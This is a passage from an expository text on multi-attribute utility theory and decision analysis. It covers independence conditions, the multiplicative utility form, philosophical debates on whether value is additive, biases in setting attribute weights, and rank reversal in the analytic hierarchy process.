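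An additive agent must pass the test. If u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂, the expected utility of a gamble is k₁ times the expected value of u₁ plus k₂ times the expected value of u₂. Each expected value depends only on the odds for its own attribute, so the way the gamble combines the attributes doesn't affect its expected utility.

Many people's preferences violate this condition. Fishburn gives the example of a choice between two gambles on two years' income, each decided by a coin flip. The first pays either $10,000 in both years or $20,000 in both. The second pays $10,000 in one year and $20,000 in the other, and the coin decides only the order. Some people prefer the second gamble because it guarantees one good year. Fishburn also cites a 1974 experiment in which Delbeke and Fauville offered people pairs of attributes, such as career and salary or destination and means of transport, and concluded that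 most of them violated the condition.

### Utility independence

A weaker condition, *utility independence*, is often more realistic. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among gambles on that attribute alone, with the others held fixed, don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed (Keeney, 1976, *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*). This extends preferential independence from sure outcomes to gambles.

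To test utility independence, an analyst could tell α that the house will be noisy and ask what guaranteed floor area would be as good as an even chance of 50 or 100 m². Suppose α says 70. The analyst then asks the same question about a quiet house. If α says 70 again, its answers fit utility independence. If it says 80, it is less cautious about space when the house is quiet, so the condition fails.

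Utility independence can hold in only one direction. α might be equally cautious about gambles on space at every noise level, but less cautious about gambles on noise in a large house, because α could move its bedroom to the back. Additive independence is always mutual, and it implies utility independence in both directions.

The reverse doesn't follow, as Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, show with an agent that cares about health and wealth:

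| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

At any fixed level of wealth, this agent prefers the gamble with the better chance of health, and the same holds for wealth at any fixed level of health, so each attribute is utility independent of the other. But the agent's expected utility is 2 when all four outcomes are equally likely and 2.5 when it has an even chance of having both or neither. Both gambles give it a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so the two attributes are not additively independent.

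### The multiplicative form

Keeney proved that with three or more attributes, a utility function is either additive or multiplicative if

- one of the attributes is utility independent of all the others, and
- each pair that contains this attribute is preferentially independent of the rest.

With ten attributes, there is one condition about gambles and nine about sure trade-offs. Keeney published the result in 1974 in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*. According to the paper, decision makers can reasonably be expected to judge such conditions, since each involves at most two attributes at a time. The paper sketches an application with six attributes to the development of Mexico City's airport. If there are only two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other.

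The multiplicative form is

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ) = Π(1 + Kkᵢuᵢ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best and all the others at their worst. An outcome with everything at its best has a utility of 1, and putting this into the formula gives the equation that fixes K:

1 + K = Π(1 + Kkᵢ)

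This equation always has the solution K = 0. If the kᵢ sum to 1, the analyst uses that solution, and the utility function is additive. Otherwise, the analyst uses the only other solution greater than −1. In both cases, the analyst therefore has to ask for n single-attribute utility functions and n constants.

For two attributes, quietness q and size s, the form can be derived in a few steps. Here u(q, 0) is the utility of the smallest house with quietness q, and u(0, s) is the utility of the noisiest house with size s.

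1. α ranks gambles on size in the same way at every noise level. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, so u(q, s) = u(q, 0) + g(q) × u(0, s), where g(q) is some positive number for each noise level.
2. The same reasoning with the attributes exchanged gives u(q, s) = u(0, s) + h(s) × u(q, 0).
3. Both expressions must agree when the house has its best size. Solving for g(q) gives 1 plus a constant times u(q, 0). Call that constant K.
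4. Since u(q, 0) = k₁u₁ and u(0, s) = k₂u₂, the first expression becomes u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂, which is the multiplicative form written out.

Suppose α says that a quiet, small house is as good as a 40% chance of a quiet, large one, with a noisy, small one otherwise. It gives the same answer for a noisy, large house. Then k₁ = k₂ = 0.4, and K must satisfy 1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)². This reduces to 0.2K = 0.16K², so K = 1.25 and

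u = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

The gamble between both and neither is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The gamble between one and the other is worth only 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so α should hope that the road has to cross the site of the extension.

### What the sign of K means

If the kᵢ sum to less than 1, K is positive, and the agent gains more from improving one attribute when the others are good. For α, making a noisy house quiet adds 0.4 if the house is small and 0.6 if it is large, so α prefers the gamble on both or neither.

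If the kᵢ sum to more than 1, K is negative, and one good attribute partly makes up for the lack of another. For example, if k₁ = k₂ = 0.7, then K is about −0.82 and u = 0.7u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.4u₁u₂. An agent with this utility function values the gamble on one or the other at 0.7 and the gamble on both or neither at 0.5, so it prefers the first, as did the people who wanted one good year.

It is tempting to conclude that quiet and space are complements for α, as a lock and its key are. The numbers don't establish this. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative form gives

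log(1 + 1.25u) = log(1 + 0.5u₁) + log(1 + 0.5u₂)

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per attribute, so α's preferences among sure outcomes are additive. On this scale, a house that is only quiet or only large scores exactly half as much as one that is both, although its utility, 0.4, is less than half as much. Perhaps space doesn't make quiet more valuable to α, and α just likes to gamble on how good a house it gets overall.

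An analyst can investigate by asking how much α would pay to have the noise removed for certain from the small house, and how much from the large one. If the amounts are the same, α's attitude to risk is enough to explain K. If α would pay far more in the large house, space does make quiet more valuable to α. The trade-off between price and quiet then depends on size, so a multiplicative function can't combine price with the other two attributes.

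### Overlapping groups

When independence fails, the analyst has to ask for more numbers. Fishburn shows that if each attribute is utility independent of the rest but the pairs don't meet their condition, the analyst must also find the utility of every combination of best and worst levels. Ten attributes have 1,024 such combinations. Two of them set the scale, so the analyst must find the utilities of the other 1,022.

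Usually, though, an attribute interacts with only a few others. Agent β, who has a car, badly wants a parking space downtown but could leave the car on the street in a village. β also wants more floor area in a village, where friends would stay the night. Parking and floor area have nothing to do with each other. β's utility function could then be

u = f(neighbourhood, floor area) + g(neighbourhood, parking)

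Neighbourhood belongs to both groups. In papers of 1967 and 1971, Fishburn worked out when sums over overlapping groups are valid, under the name "interdependent additivity". Bacchus and Grove, who had not seen the idea defined explicitly, call the condition *generalised additive independence* and derive it from another of Fishburn's theorems. The condition requires the agent to be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group.

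To test whether floor area and parking interact for β, an analyst could fix the neighbourhood as downtown and offer two coin tosses. One gives either a large house with a garage or a small house without one, and the other gives either a large house without a garage or a small house with one. If β prefers one toss instead of being indifferent, perhaps because it expects guests with cars, the two attributes interact and need a group of their own.

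The table shows how many numbers an analyst needs if every attribute has five levels. The row for overlapping pairs is based on two pairs for three attributes, as in β's case, and a chain of nine pairs for ten attributes.

| Form of the utility function | Three attributes | Ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 11 | 39 |
| Multiplicative | 12 | 40 |
| Sum over overlapping pairs | 43 | 183 |
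| No structure | 123 | 9,765,623 |

β's 43 comes from two tables of 25 entries each, or 50 in all. Five of the entries are redundant, because for each of the five neighbourhoods β could add any amount to its entries in one table and subtract it in the other without changing a single total. Two more are free because the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary.

That redundancy also makes it hard to ask people for the numbers. The entry for "large house, downtown" has no meaning on its own, since β can shift part of it into the other table. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) handles this by separating local values, which involve one group and the few attributes it depends on, from scaling constants that apply to whole outcomes. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) relies almost entirely on questions about a few attributes, because people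 find it hard to compare complete outcomes with many attributes. It also chooses questions by how much the answers are likely to improve the decision, since a good decision often doesn't require knowing the whole utility function.

Sums over groups also make the expected utility of a gamble easier to compute, because β needs only the probabilities of the combinations within each group and can ignore how the groups vary together. A multiplicative function has fewer parameters but generally doesn't allow this shortcut.

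The definition does not limit the size of a group, so one group may contain every attribute. Any utility function then satisfies generalised additive independence. Saying that an agent's utility satisfies it is therefore informative about the agent only when the groups are small.

### Organic unities

Philosophers have discussed interacting parts for over a century, mostly without using gambles. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) introduces the problem with the example of a life and its days. Many people would rather have a life that starts badly and ends well than the same days in the opposite order. This preference conflicts with the simplest view, which is that a life is as good as the total of its days.

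In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. A whole for which the two differ is an *organic unity*. Moore's best-known example is the experience of seeing something beautiful. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The intrinsic value of a thing depends only on what the thing is like in itself. One can judge it by imagining that the thing exists alone.
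2. A part therefore has the same intrinsic value inside a whole as it has outside.
3. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little intrinsic value, and so does bare consciousness.
4. Consciousness of a beautiful object has great intrinsic value, far more than the two parts have together.
5. So the value of a whole is not always the sum of the values of its parts.

One can accept the example but reject the second step. The philosopher Guy Fletcher compares Moore's view with Jonathan Dancy's, who thinks a part's value can change with context. In α's case, Moore would say that quiet is always worth 0.4 and that a quiet, large house has an extra 0.2 as a whole. Dancy could say that quiet is worth 0.4 in a small house and 0.6 in a large one. Each house has the same utility under both descriptions, so we can't tell from α's choices which is right.

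Moore's principle forbids only assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Many wholes may still be sums. Decision analysts agree, since they test for additive independence before they add. If they disagree with Moore, it is about what to do when the test fails.

### The additive fallacy

A common form of moral argument skips the test. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that active euthanasia, in which a doctor kills a patient, is no worse in itself than passive euthanasia, in which the doctor lets the patient die. He compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One does it. The other finds the cousin already drowning, and stands by and watches. The argument can be set out like this:

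1. The two cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
2. Neither man behaves worse than the other.
3. So whether the man kills or lets die is morally irrelevant here.
4. If a factor makes no difference in one pair of cases that are otherwise alike, it makes no difference in any.
5. So it makes no difference to euthanasia either.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls this type of reasoning a contrast argument. He objects to the fourth step, which would be correct if each factor added a fixed amount to the moral status of an act, whatever the other factors were. A zero difference between the two drownings would then show that the amount is zero everywhere. But nobody has shown that moral factors add up in this way, and if they interact, a factor may matter in one setting and not in another.

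Parking illustrates the mistake. Someone who has no car and can't let out a garage is indifferent between two flats that are identical except that one has a garage. It doesn't follow that garages are worthless to β.

Rachels may still be right that killing is never worse than letting die, but if Kagan's objection holds, two drowning cases can't prove it. The objection also applies to analysts who vary one attribute while holding the others at convenient levels, then use the result at all other levels. In α's utility function, a test in a small house would put the value of quiet at 0.4, which is a third too low for a large house.

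### A missing objective

Many decision analysts blame such interactions on badly structured attributes, so their standard answer is to restructure the attributes. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, recommends finding out why the attributes interact, then dividing them into components or replacing them with others that interact less.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, takes the same approach in ethics. He likes cycling and listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once because he can't focus on either. He concludes that he also cares about focus, because if only cycling and music mattered to him, he would have to want both together.

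Suppose α explains its own interaction by saying that it wants friends to stay the night. They would need a spare room and enough quiet to sleep, so u₁u₂ can serve as a rough score for how well a house suits guests. Call it u₃. α's utility function becomes

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₃

This is a weighted sum, although u₃ can't vary independently of the other two. The interaction term has become a named objective. Abbas describes a value function for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich that includes a similar attribute, the ratio of peanut butter to jelly, alongside the thickness of each.

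The philosopher John Broome uses a related device in *Weighing Goods* (1991) to defend the axioms of rational preference. He imagines a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, Maurice would choose the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" are different outcomes. Schwarz adds a part to the list of things that matter, while Broome splits an outcome in two, but both remove an apparent breach of the rules by using a finer description.

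### Can anything be made additive?

One objection is that a finer description is always available. If every failure of additivity reveals a hidden objective, no preference could count against additivity, and calling someone's values additive would give us no information about them.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, proves a version of this. His main example is a view often attributed to Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown gives the four possibilities illustrative values of 6, 4, 2 and 0. Virtue and happiness can't add up to these, since happiness raises the value in one case and lowers it in the other. But Graham Oddie, another philosopher, had suggested replacing happiness with desert, meaning that people get what they deserve. With 4 points for virtue and 2 for desert, the sums come out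 right:

| Person | Value | From virtue | From desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Brown then shows that no such insight is necessary. His parts are propositions that each rule out one possibility, and he calculates their values backwards from the totals. For the table above, they are:

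- The person isn't both virtuous and happy: −2
- The person isn't both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- The person isn't both vicious and unhappy: 2
- The person isn't both vicious and happy: 4

Three of these are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their values add up to 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The other totals also come out right, and the method works for any values of the wholes. Brown anticipates the objection that this is cheating because the parts don't explain anything. He replies that he is asking only whether additivity rules out any values for wholes, and it doesn't.

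He concludes that additivity is unimportant when the parts can't exist separately. One can cut a painting into quarters and hang one of them, so it matters whether that quarter is any good alone. But nobody can make a person "virtuous or unhappy" without making them something more specific, and only the specific result matters in practice. His conclusion seems to apply to houses too, since α can't buy quiet without also buying some floor area.

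α can still use the values of parts to evaluate houses it hasn't seen yet and to explain its choices. Schwarz makes a similar point about ethics in *On Brown on the composition of value*, where he says that people judge outcomes by their pros and cons and don't start with a value for each complete possibility. He isn't sure how to answer Brown's charge that the choice of basic parts is arbitrary, and he concedes that additivity fits any values if each complete possibility may count as a single part. He treats additivity as a rule for thinking about value: people should keep looking for parts when the values of those they have listed don't add up to the value of the whole.

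Oddie's proposal shows that the rule can exclude some opinions. The sum of virtue and desert works only if it is exactly as bad for a virtuous person to be unhappy as for a vicious person to be happy. In the table, each lowers the value by 2 points. Someone who thinks it worse to make the virtuous suffer has to reject that sum, even if they share Kant's ranking. They could put happiness back as a third part, but if they also added a constant, they would have four adjustable numbers for four values. Those numbers could fit any opinion, so additivity would no longer exclude anything.

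Some views of value can't be made additive even by choosing new parts, if the parts have to be independent. Suppose nothing has any value unless the person is both virtuous and happy. Oddie shows that no two independent yes-or-no features can add up to this. If the valuable outcome has both features, gaining either one alone adds nothing, so having both should be worth no more than having neither. Brown objects that demanding independent features is arbitrary, because a set of exactly five possibilities could then never be additive (five is prime, so the possibilities can't form a grid). The demand is less arbitrary in decision analysis, where an analyst wants attributes that can vary separately because otherwise the analyst can't ask α about one while the others stay fixed.

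Broome limits his device too, by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish two ways of staying at home if cowardice is a reason to care, but he may not distinguish them by the day of the week just to make his preferences fit the axioms. This limit keeps the axioms from being empty. But somebody then has to decide what it is rational to care about, and the axioms of preference don't determine that.

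An analyst can often avoid that question by checking whether the new objective predicts anything. α's sum with u₃ gives every house the same utility as before, so at first the new objective only renames a term, but α's reason for including it can be tested. Suppose a guesthouse opens next door. If α values the combination of quiet and space only because friends could stay, the extra 0.2 should disappear, and α should become indifferent between the gamble on both or neither and the gamble on one or the other. If α still prefers both or neither, the wish to have friends stay does not explain the extra 0.2.

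There may be no missing objective. If α would pay the same to remove the noise from a small house as from a large one, its preference between the gambles can come from its attitude to risk, and an analyst who insists on a hidden objective will be inventing one. The multiplicative form represents such an agent with one extra number. If quiet and space do interact but α can't say why, the analyst can put them in one group, ask about their combinations directly, and add the group's value to the values of the other attributes.

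## Weights and the biases in setting them

α gave costs a weight of 0.5 while it was scoring prices from 1 at $0 down to 0 at $220,000, the highest price on the broker's list. Suppose α now extends the scale to $440,000, to leave room for dearer houses that may come up later. The village house's price then scores 0.568 instead of 0.136, and the downtown house's scores 0.5 instead of 0. If α leaves the weights alone, the village house wins.

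| House | Original scale | Wider scale, same weights | Wider scale, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.709 |
| Village | 0.388 | 0.604 | 0.592 |
| Downtown | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0.533 |

α hasn't changed its mind about anything. But on the wider scale a weight of 0.5 is the gain from saving $440,000 rather than $220,000, so every dollar counts for half as much. α now appears willing to pay $2,112 for an extra square metre, twice the earlier figure.

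Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the rule for correcting this. If the new range makes the difference in value between the worst and best levels T times as large, an attribute with weight w should get

w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

and every other weight should be divided by the same Tw + 1 − w. Here T is 2, so the weight on costs rises to 0.667, and centrality, quietness and size fall to 0.2, 0.053 and 0.08. The old order returns. T is the ratio of the two ranges only because α scores price on a straight line. If α thought every price above $220,000 equally out of reach, T would be 1 and the weights could stay as they were.

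An analyst who asks α "how important are costs to you?" doesn't know which range of costs α has in mind when it answers. The British government's guidance for its own analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), forbids setting weights by importance alone and gives the example of choosing a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but it should get a low weight if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, because it then hardly helps to choose between them.

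### Two ways to ask

*Swing weighting* includes each attribute's range in the question. α can use the broker's three attributes for this, since no house could be worst for both centrality and quietness (the suburb is the least central neighbourhood and downtown is the noisiest).

1. α imagines a house with the worst level of everything: 50 m² in the suburb for $220,000.
2. It picks the one attribute it would most like to move from worst to best. It picks price, and that swing gets 100 points.
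3. It rates the other swings against this one. Moving the house from the suburb to downtown might be worth 52 points, and enlarging it to 100 m² might be worth 24.
4. It divides each number by their sum, 176, which gives weights of 0.57, 0.30 and 0.14.

These answers are consistent with α's earlier scores, in which the three swings added 0.5, 0.26 and 0.12. A real buyer would probably say 50 and 25. In a government workshop, a facilitator tries to get the group to agree on each number, then tests how much any remaining disagreement matters. In the guidance's example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60%, at the expense of two others, puts a different option first.

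The *tradeoff procedure*, which comes from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book, avoids ratings. α again starts from the worst house and finds the most important swing, but then only has to say which houses are equally good:

1. One house has 100 m² and is otherwise as bad as possible, so it costs $220,000.
2. The other has 50 m² in the same suburb. The analyst lowers its price until α can't choose between the two.
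3. Suppose that happens at $167,200. Saving $52,800 scores 0.24 on the price scale, so the weight on floor area is 0.24 times the weight on price.
4. The analyst repeats this for neighbourhood. Together with the requirement that the weights sum to 1, the answers determine all three.

In general, if improving the most important attribute B from its worst level to x is worth as much as a full swing on attribute k, then w_k = w_B v_B(x). This procedure takes more effort than rating swings, because α has to imagine hypothetical houses and the analyst has to know first how the score varies with price. The psychologist Ward Edwards designed a quicker method, SMART, for people who find such questions too difficult. They give the least important attribute 10 points and rate the others as multiples of it.

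### Do people notice the range?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested SMART on students at the University of Southern California. Twenty of them gave usable weights for choosing an apartment and for siting a liquefied natural gas plant, each described by six attributes. They then did both problems again after the range of one attribute had changed. In the apartment problem, for example, the number of break-ins a year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and 0 to 15 in the other. The instructions were to take ranges into account.

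Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, about as many as guessing would produce, and one was correct. Most of the 19 moved too little. The required changes were fairly small, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some real sensitivity. The errors also had little effect on the choice of best option, which differed between the student's weights and the correct ones in only 3 of the 40 cases.

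A second experiment made the change obvious. It used three cars that did 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon and also differed in how heavy they were. The students were told that the experimenter gave mileage twice the weight of the other attribute, and that somebody had then found a way to double every car's mileage, which makes the correct ratio 4 to 1. Of 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and 5 gave the right answer. Another 35 were told that the weights should change, and only 7 of them moved the weight in the right direction.

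Some of the answers in the "wrong" direction may have been sensible. Over 100 miles, a car that does 10 miles per gallon burns 6.7 gallons more than one that does 30. After the doubling, the worst car burns only 3.3 gallons more than the best. A student who thought about fuel bills would therefore have halved the ratio to 1 to 1. The experimenter's scores rose in equal steps with miles per gallon, which implies 4 to 1, but few drivers would have reason to score cars that way. Neither approach justifies leaving the weights unchanged, which was the most common answer in the first group.

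Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that people treat importance as a fixed property of an attribute and judge it over a plausible range they already have in mind. If so, asking them to weight that intuitive range might work better. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested this and found that weights for the intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges. People also adjusted their weights too little when the range changed, though the error was smaller when the weights were inferred by regression than when people stated ratios of importance directly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared importance ratings with swing and tradeoff weights in two experiments. The importance ratings did not change with the range at all, which is a good reason to drop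 the word "importance" from the question.

### Splitting an objective

The shape of the value tree also affects the weights. Suppose α doesn't know how to weight its objectives, so it weights them equally. If the objectives are costs, centrality and comfort, comfort gets a third of the weight. If the analyst instead splits comfort into quietness and size and presents a flat list of four attributes, each gets a quarter, so comfort gets half in total.

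If the weights are equal thirds, with comfort's third divided equally between quietness and size, α would buy the village house even if it cost $41,000 more than it does. Giving each of the four attributes a quarter instead raises this to $184,000 more.

People who do have views about their objectives make a milder version of the same mistake. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people value trees with three objectives, specified by three, four, five or six attributes in all. Objectives spelled out in more detail got significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat weaker with those that derived weights from judgements of whole alternatives. Weber and colleagues think that detail makes an objective more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

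On that explanation, the flat list can give the more accurate weights. People overlook many of their own objectives, and α may have forgotten about noise when it weighted "comfort" as a single word. If so, seeing "quietness" on the page would bring its answer closer to what it wants. The experiment shows that the two ways of asking produce different weights, but an analyst needs other evidence to tell which are right.

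Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that earlier studies measured the effect by comparing average weights across large groups, because averages do not show how individuals set their weights. If four buyers each give 0.7 to a different attribute and 0.1 to each of the others, the average weights are all 0.25, as if every buyer thought the attributes equally important. An average increase of 0.1 in the weight on comfort could mean that everybody is slightly biased, or that a third of the group is badly biased and the rest not at all.

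They also show that weights based only on a ranking of the attributes can produce the effect without any psychological cause. One simple rule gives three attributes weights in the ratio 3:2:1. α ranks comfort last, so comfort gets 1/6. When comfort is split into size and quietness, the ratio becomes 4:3:2:1, and these two, ranked last, get 3/10 between them. Comfort's total weight nearly doubles, although α still ranks it last. A person who can rank attributes reliably but can't say much more about them might set weights in a similar way.

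### Correcting the answers

If a bias is regular enough, an analyst can try to correct for it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) assume that people first divide the weight equally at each split of the tree, then adjust towards what they really think but stop too soon, so their stated weights are too close together.

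A simple version shows how this makes correction possible. Suppose that α's real weight for comfort is c, and that a fraction λ of its answer comes from the equal division. Comfort is one of three branches in the tree and two of four entries in the flat list, so α will state

- λ/3 + (1 − λ)c in the tree, and
- λ/2 + (1 − λ)c in the flat list.

If α's stated weight is 0.253 in the tree and 0.32 in the list, the difference of 0.067 must be λ/6, so the bias λ is 0.4 and the preference c is 0.2. Both sets of answers are needed to separate the bias from the preference.

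Jacobi and Hobbs collected two such sets of weights from each participant. The participants, employees of an electric utility, weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, and their answers fitted the model. Having both sets for each person makes the study less exposed to the complaint about averages. However, the correction assumes that each participant has real weights underlying the stated ones. An employee who had never thought about how to trade air pollution against electricity prices may have had none, in which case the corrected weight is only another guess. When there is time, it seems safer to show people both sets and ask them to resolve the difference.

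### Anchoring in the tradeoff procedure

In the tradeoff procedure, people adjust a level until two options are equally good, instead of judging importance directly. Psychologists have found that people who adjust from a starting point, or *anchor*, tend to stop too close to it. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) works out how this would distort the weights.

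Suppose α lowers the price of the small house from $220,000 until it is as attractive as the large one. If α stops too soon, it will seem to value space less than it does. The middle attributes therefore get too little weight when the most important attribute is the yardstick. An analyst can also use the least important attribute as the yardstick, and improve each of the others until the improvement matches a full swing on the yardstick. Stopping too soon then makes a small improvement in a middle attribute seem worth the whole swing, so the middle attributes get too much weight.

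Sun and colleagues recruited 440 people in six European countries, and 336 gave usable answers. Participants chose between apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), commuting distance (5 to 15 km) and distance to a shopping centre (100 to 500 m), and everyone answered with both yardsticks. Rent mattered most to 85% of them.

| Yardstick | Most important attribute | Middle attribute | Least important attribute |
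|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The two yardsticks differ in the predicted direction for all three attributes. One participant's answers show the kind of inconsistency behind these averages. This participant valued shortening the commute from 15 to 5 km as much as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000, which on their own scores was 0.42 of the full swing in rent. They also said that having the shops nearby was worth a quarter of the swing in rent and half of the swing in commuting. The comparisons with shops imply that the swing in commuting was worth 0.5 of the swing in rent, rather than 0.42.

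The last row of the table shows the proposed remedy, the *best–worst tradeoff*. It uses the answers from both yardsticks and chooses the weights that minimize the largest discrepancy between their ratios and the stated ratios. For this participant, the weight on commuting was 0.250 with rent as the yardstick, 0.286 with shopping, and 0.264 with both.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the remedy reduces the bias because its weights mostly lie between the other two sets, but with three attributes this follows mathematically, whatever people answer. Nobody knows the participants' true weights. If people stop equally short in both directions, a value in between is likely to be closer to the truth, but the experiment couldn't test whether they do. It also left out a step of the full method, in which people see their inconsistencies and revise their answers.

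The choice of yardstick can affect decisions. Sun and colleagues generated 100 sets of five apartments and ranked each set with each participant's weights. The rankings from the two yardsticks had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they put roughly 15% of pairs of apartments in opposite orders. Using both yardsticks takes 2N − 3 questions for N attributes, compared with N − 1 for one yardstick, so ten attributes require 17 questions instead of 9.

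### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) requires still more comparisons, 45 for ten attributes, but each is easy to make. The decision maker says how many times more important one attribute is than another, usually by choosing from verbal descriptions that stand for the numbers 1 to 9. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) describes AHP as one of the most widely used methods for decisions with several criteria.

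Suppose α says that costs are twice as important as fun, fun is twice as important as comfort, and costs are three times as important as comfort. The answers go into a matrix C, in which c_ij says how many times more important criterion i is than criterion j:

| | Costs | Fun | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fun | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Comfort | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

If α were perfectly consistent, each entry in the matrix C would be the ratio of two weights, w_i/w_j, and multiplying C by the list of weights w would return n times w, where n is the number of criteria. α isn't quite consistent, since the two ratios of 2 imply a third ratio of 4, but α gave 3. Saaty therefore uses the weights that satisfy Cw = λw for the largest possible λ. Here they are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, with λ = 3.009. The further λ exceeds n, the less consistent the answers are, and a *consistency ratio* compares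 this excess with that of random answers. Saaty accepts ratios below 0.1, and α's is about 0.01.

α then compares the houses in the same way on each criterion, scales each set of scores to sum to 1, and adds up the weighted scores.

Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, criticizes the verbal scale. "Weakly more important" stands for 3 and "absolutely more important" for 9, so anyone who finds A weakly more important than B, and B weakly more important than C, must find A absolutely more important than C to be consistent, since 3 × 3 = 9. Mazurek and Calvo found that the numbers assigned to the words can change the ranking. Astronauts had compared facilities for a planned space station near the Moon, and NASA's manual counted "more important" as 2. Among six of the facilities, this put trash removal slightly ahead of a table, but counting the same answers as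 6 puts the table ahead. The ranking can't change this way if each weight is the geometric mean of its row in the comparison matrix, because strengthening every preference equally raises all the weights to the same power. By that method, the two facilities tie.

### A new house reverses the old order

The longest dispute about AHP concerns a different kind of reversal, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear reported in 1983. They added a copy of the best alternative and found that a different alternative then ranked first. A choice between two houses can be reversed in the same way. Suppose α cares equally about quiet and fun. The village house is four times as good as the downtown house for quiet, and the downtown house is three times as good for fun.

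| | Quiet (0.5) | Fun (0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 4/5 | 1/4 | 0.525 |
| Downtown | 1/5 | 3/4 | 0.475 |

α prefers the village house. Then a builder finishes an identical house next door to it.

| | Quiet (0.5) | Fun (0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 4/9 | 1/5 | 0.322 |
| Village, next door | 4/9 | 1/5 | 0.322 |
| Downtown | 1/9 | 3/5 | 0.356 |

Now the downtown house wins, although α would give the same answers as before about the first two houses and the two criteria.

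The scaling causes this. α's unscaled scores for quiet now add up to 9 instead of 5, so one unit of quiet has shrunk from 1/5 to 1/9, while one unit of fun has shrunk only from 1/4 to 1/5. The weights should have changed to compensate, as they should have when α extended its price scale. With weights of 0.59 for quiet and 0.41 for fun, the village house is ahead again by the original ratio.

Adding an alternative can change the ranking even if it isn't a copy of an existing one. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, starts with two tied alternatives, A and B, and adds a third that is worse than B on one criterion and equal to it on the other. A then beats B by 23/60 to 21/60. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) reports that deleting a criterion can have a similar effect, even if all the alternatives score the same on it. In α's tree, if all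 the houses were the same size and size were deleted, quietness would take the whole weight of comfort, and its own weight would rise from 0.08 to 0.2.

### Is it a flaw?

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls the method's rankings arbitrary. He criticizes the assumption, made in almost every published application, that one can set the weights at the top of a hierarchy without looking at what lies below. He proposes combining AHP with multi-attribute utility theory, where a weight refers to a definite range.

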